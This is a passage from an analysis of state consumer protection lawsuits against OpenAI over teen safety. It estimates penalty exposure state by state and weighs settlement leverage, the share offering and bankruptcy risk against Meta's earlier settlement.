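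A negotiated term would avoid most of these problems. After the Hugging Face hack, Iowa led 15 states in demanding transparency from OpenAI, according to the Iowa Attorney General. OpenAI could agree to report any similar incident to the states within a few days, which would burden it much less than pausing its research.

### OpenAI's exposure to penalties

The eight states' general consumer protection statutes allow very different penalties:

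| State | Maximum per violation | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona | $10,000 | The violation must be willful |
| Arkansas | $10,000 | Up to $10,000 more if it hurt an older or disabled person |
| Idaho | $5,000 | — |
| Iowa | $40,000 | One campaign may count as one violation, however many people saw it |
| Kansas | $10,000 | A continuing practice can count once a day |
| Montana | $10,000 | The violation must be willful |
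| Nebraska | $2,000 | Its separate design code for online services allows up to $50,000 |
| West Virginia | $5,000 | The violations must be repeated and willful |

Arizona is a useful example because it has the most residents of the eight. If it has 500,000 residents aged 13 to 17 and half of them use ChatGPT, it has 250,000 teenage users. The New Mexico jury counted violations equal to about 18 percent of that state's teenage users. If a court in Arizona did the same, it would find 45,000 violations on one count. At $10,000 each, OpenAI would owe $450 million.

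The maximum penalty depends almost entirely on how the court counts violations. It would be $2.5 billion if the court counted each of the 250,000 teenage users as a violation, but $10,000 if it treated one misleading campaign as a single violation. Iowa has the highest general maximum per violation, but its rule on repeated conduct could leave it with one of the smallest totals. Even 100 separate misleading statements would bring in at most $4 million there.

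Meta guaranteed the settling states about $40 per resident, which would be roughly $300 million for a state of Arizona's size. A payment at that rate would be plausible for Arizona if it could prove willful deception and persuade a judge to count users individually. Iowa would have much more trouble justifying the same rate.

### Who has more bargaining power?

Meta faced a coalition whose members have more than 280 million residents. The eight states suing OpenAI have about 24 million, so OpenAI could lose to all of them and still have to deal with the states where most Americans live. It therefore has less reason than Meta had to make a generous offer now, unless the offer brings in other states.

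More states may well sue. New York issued a subpoena in June on behalf of 42 states, and eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* calls it the broadest state investigation of an AI company. Florida had sued in June and British Columbia in September, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, and Law360 reported that Texas followed later in October.

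Many private plaintiffs are also suing OpenAI. The blog post *8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2026) unofficially counts about 80 injury and state suits in the United States, plus 29 over copyright. The count may be slightly high, since the blog lists Pennsylvania as suing OpenAI but links to the state's complaint against Character.AI.

The two companies' finances are very different. Meta earns nearly $60 billion a quarter from advertising, and its settlement is worth about 1 percent of its market value, Gioino reported. OpenAI's planned share offering could value it at nearly $1 trillion, so a $1 billion settlement would be about 0.1 percent of its value. But a company pays settlements in cash, and Chat GPT Is Eating the World cites analysts who expect OpenAI to face a funding crisis by 2027, even without counting what it might owe in lawsuits.

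The share offering gives the states some leverage. OpenAI would have to disclose a serious state lawsuit to investors, as The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally* explains. Investors dislike a liability they can't estimate, so OpenAI might pay more to settle before it sells shares than it would afterward.

The blog also suggests that lawyers should consider how an OpenAI bankruptcy would work. It compares OpenAI with Johnson & Johnson, which tried to limit what it owed over talcum powder by putting a subsidiary into bankruptcy. The comparison is weak because courts rejected Johnson & Johnson's attempts. In 2023, an appeals court did so because the subsidiary was not in financial distress. OpenAI could more easily show distress if its funding ran out.

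The possibility that OpenAI could go bankrupt should affect what the states ask for. A bankrupt company generally still has to obey consumer protection orders, but a state must join the other creditors to collect a penalty. Meta's schedule of ten annual payments would therefore be a poor model for OpenAI. The states would do better to take a smaller sum immediately and concentrate on changes to ChatGPT.

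OpenAI could also threaten to withdraw. Meta threatened in April to pull its apps out of New Mexico rather than accept the state's demands, according to Gioino. OpenAI could stop serving teenagers in the eight states and lose only a small part of its business. But the threat might not worry the attorneys general much, since Florida is already asking a judge to keep minors off ChatGPT.
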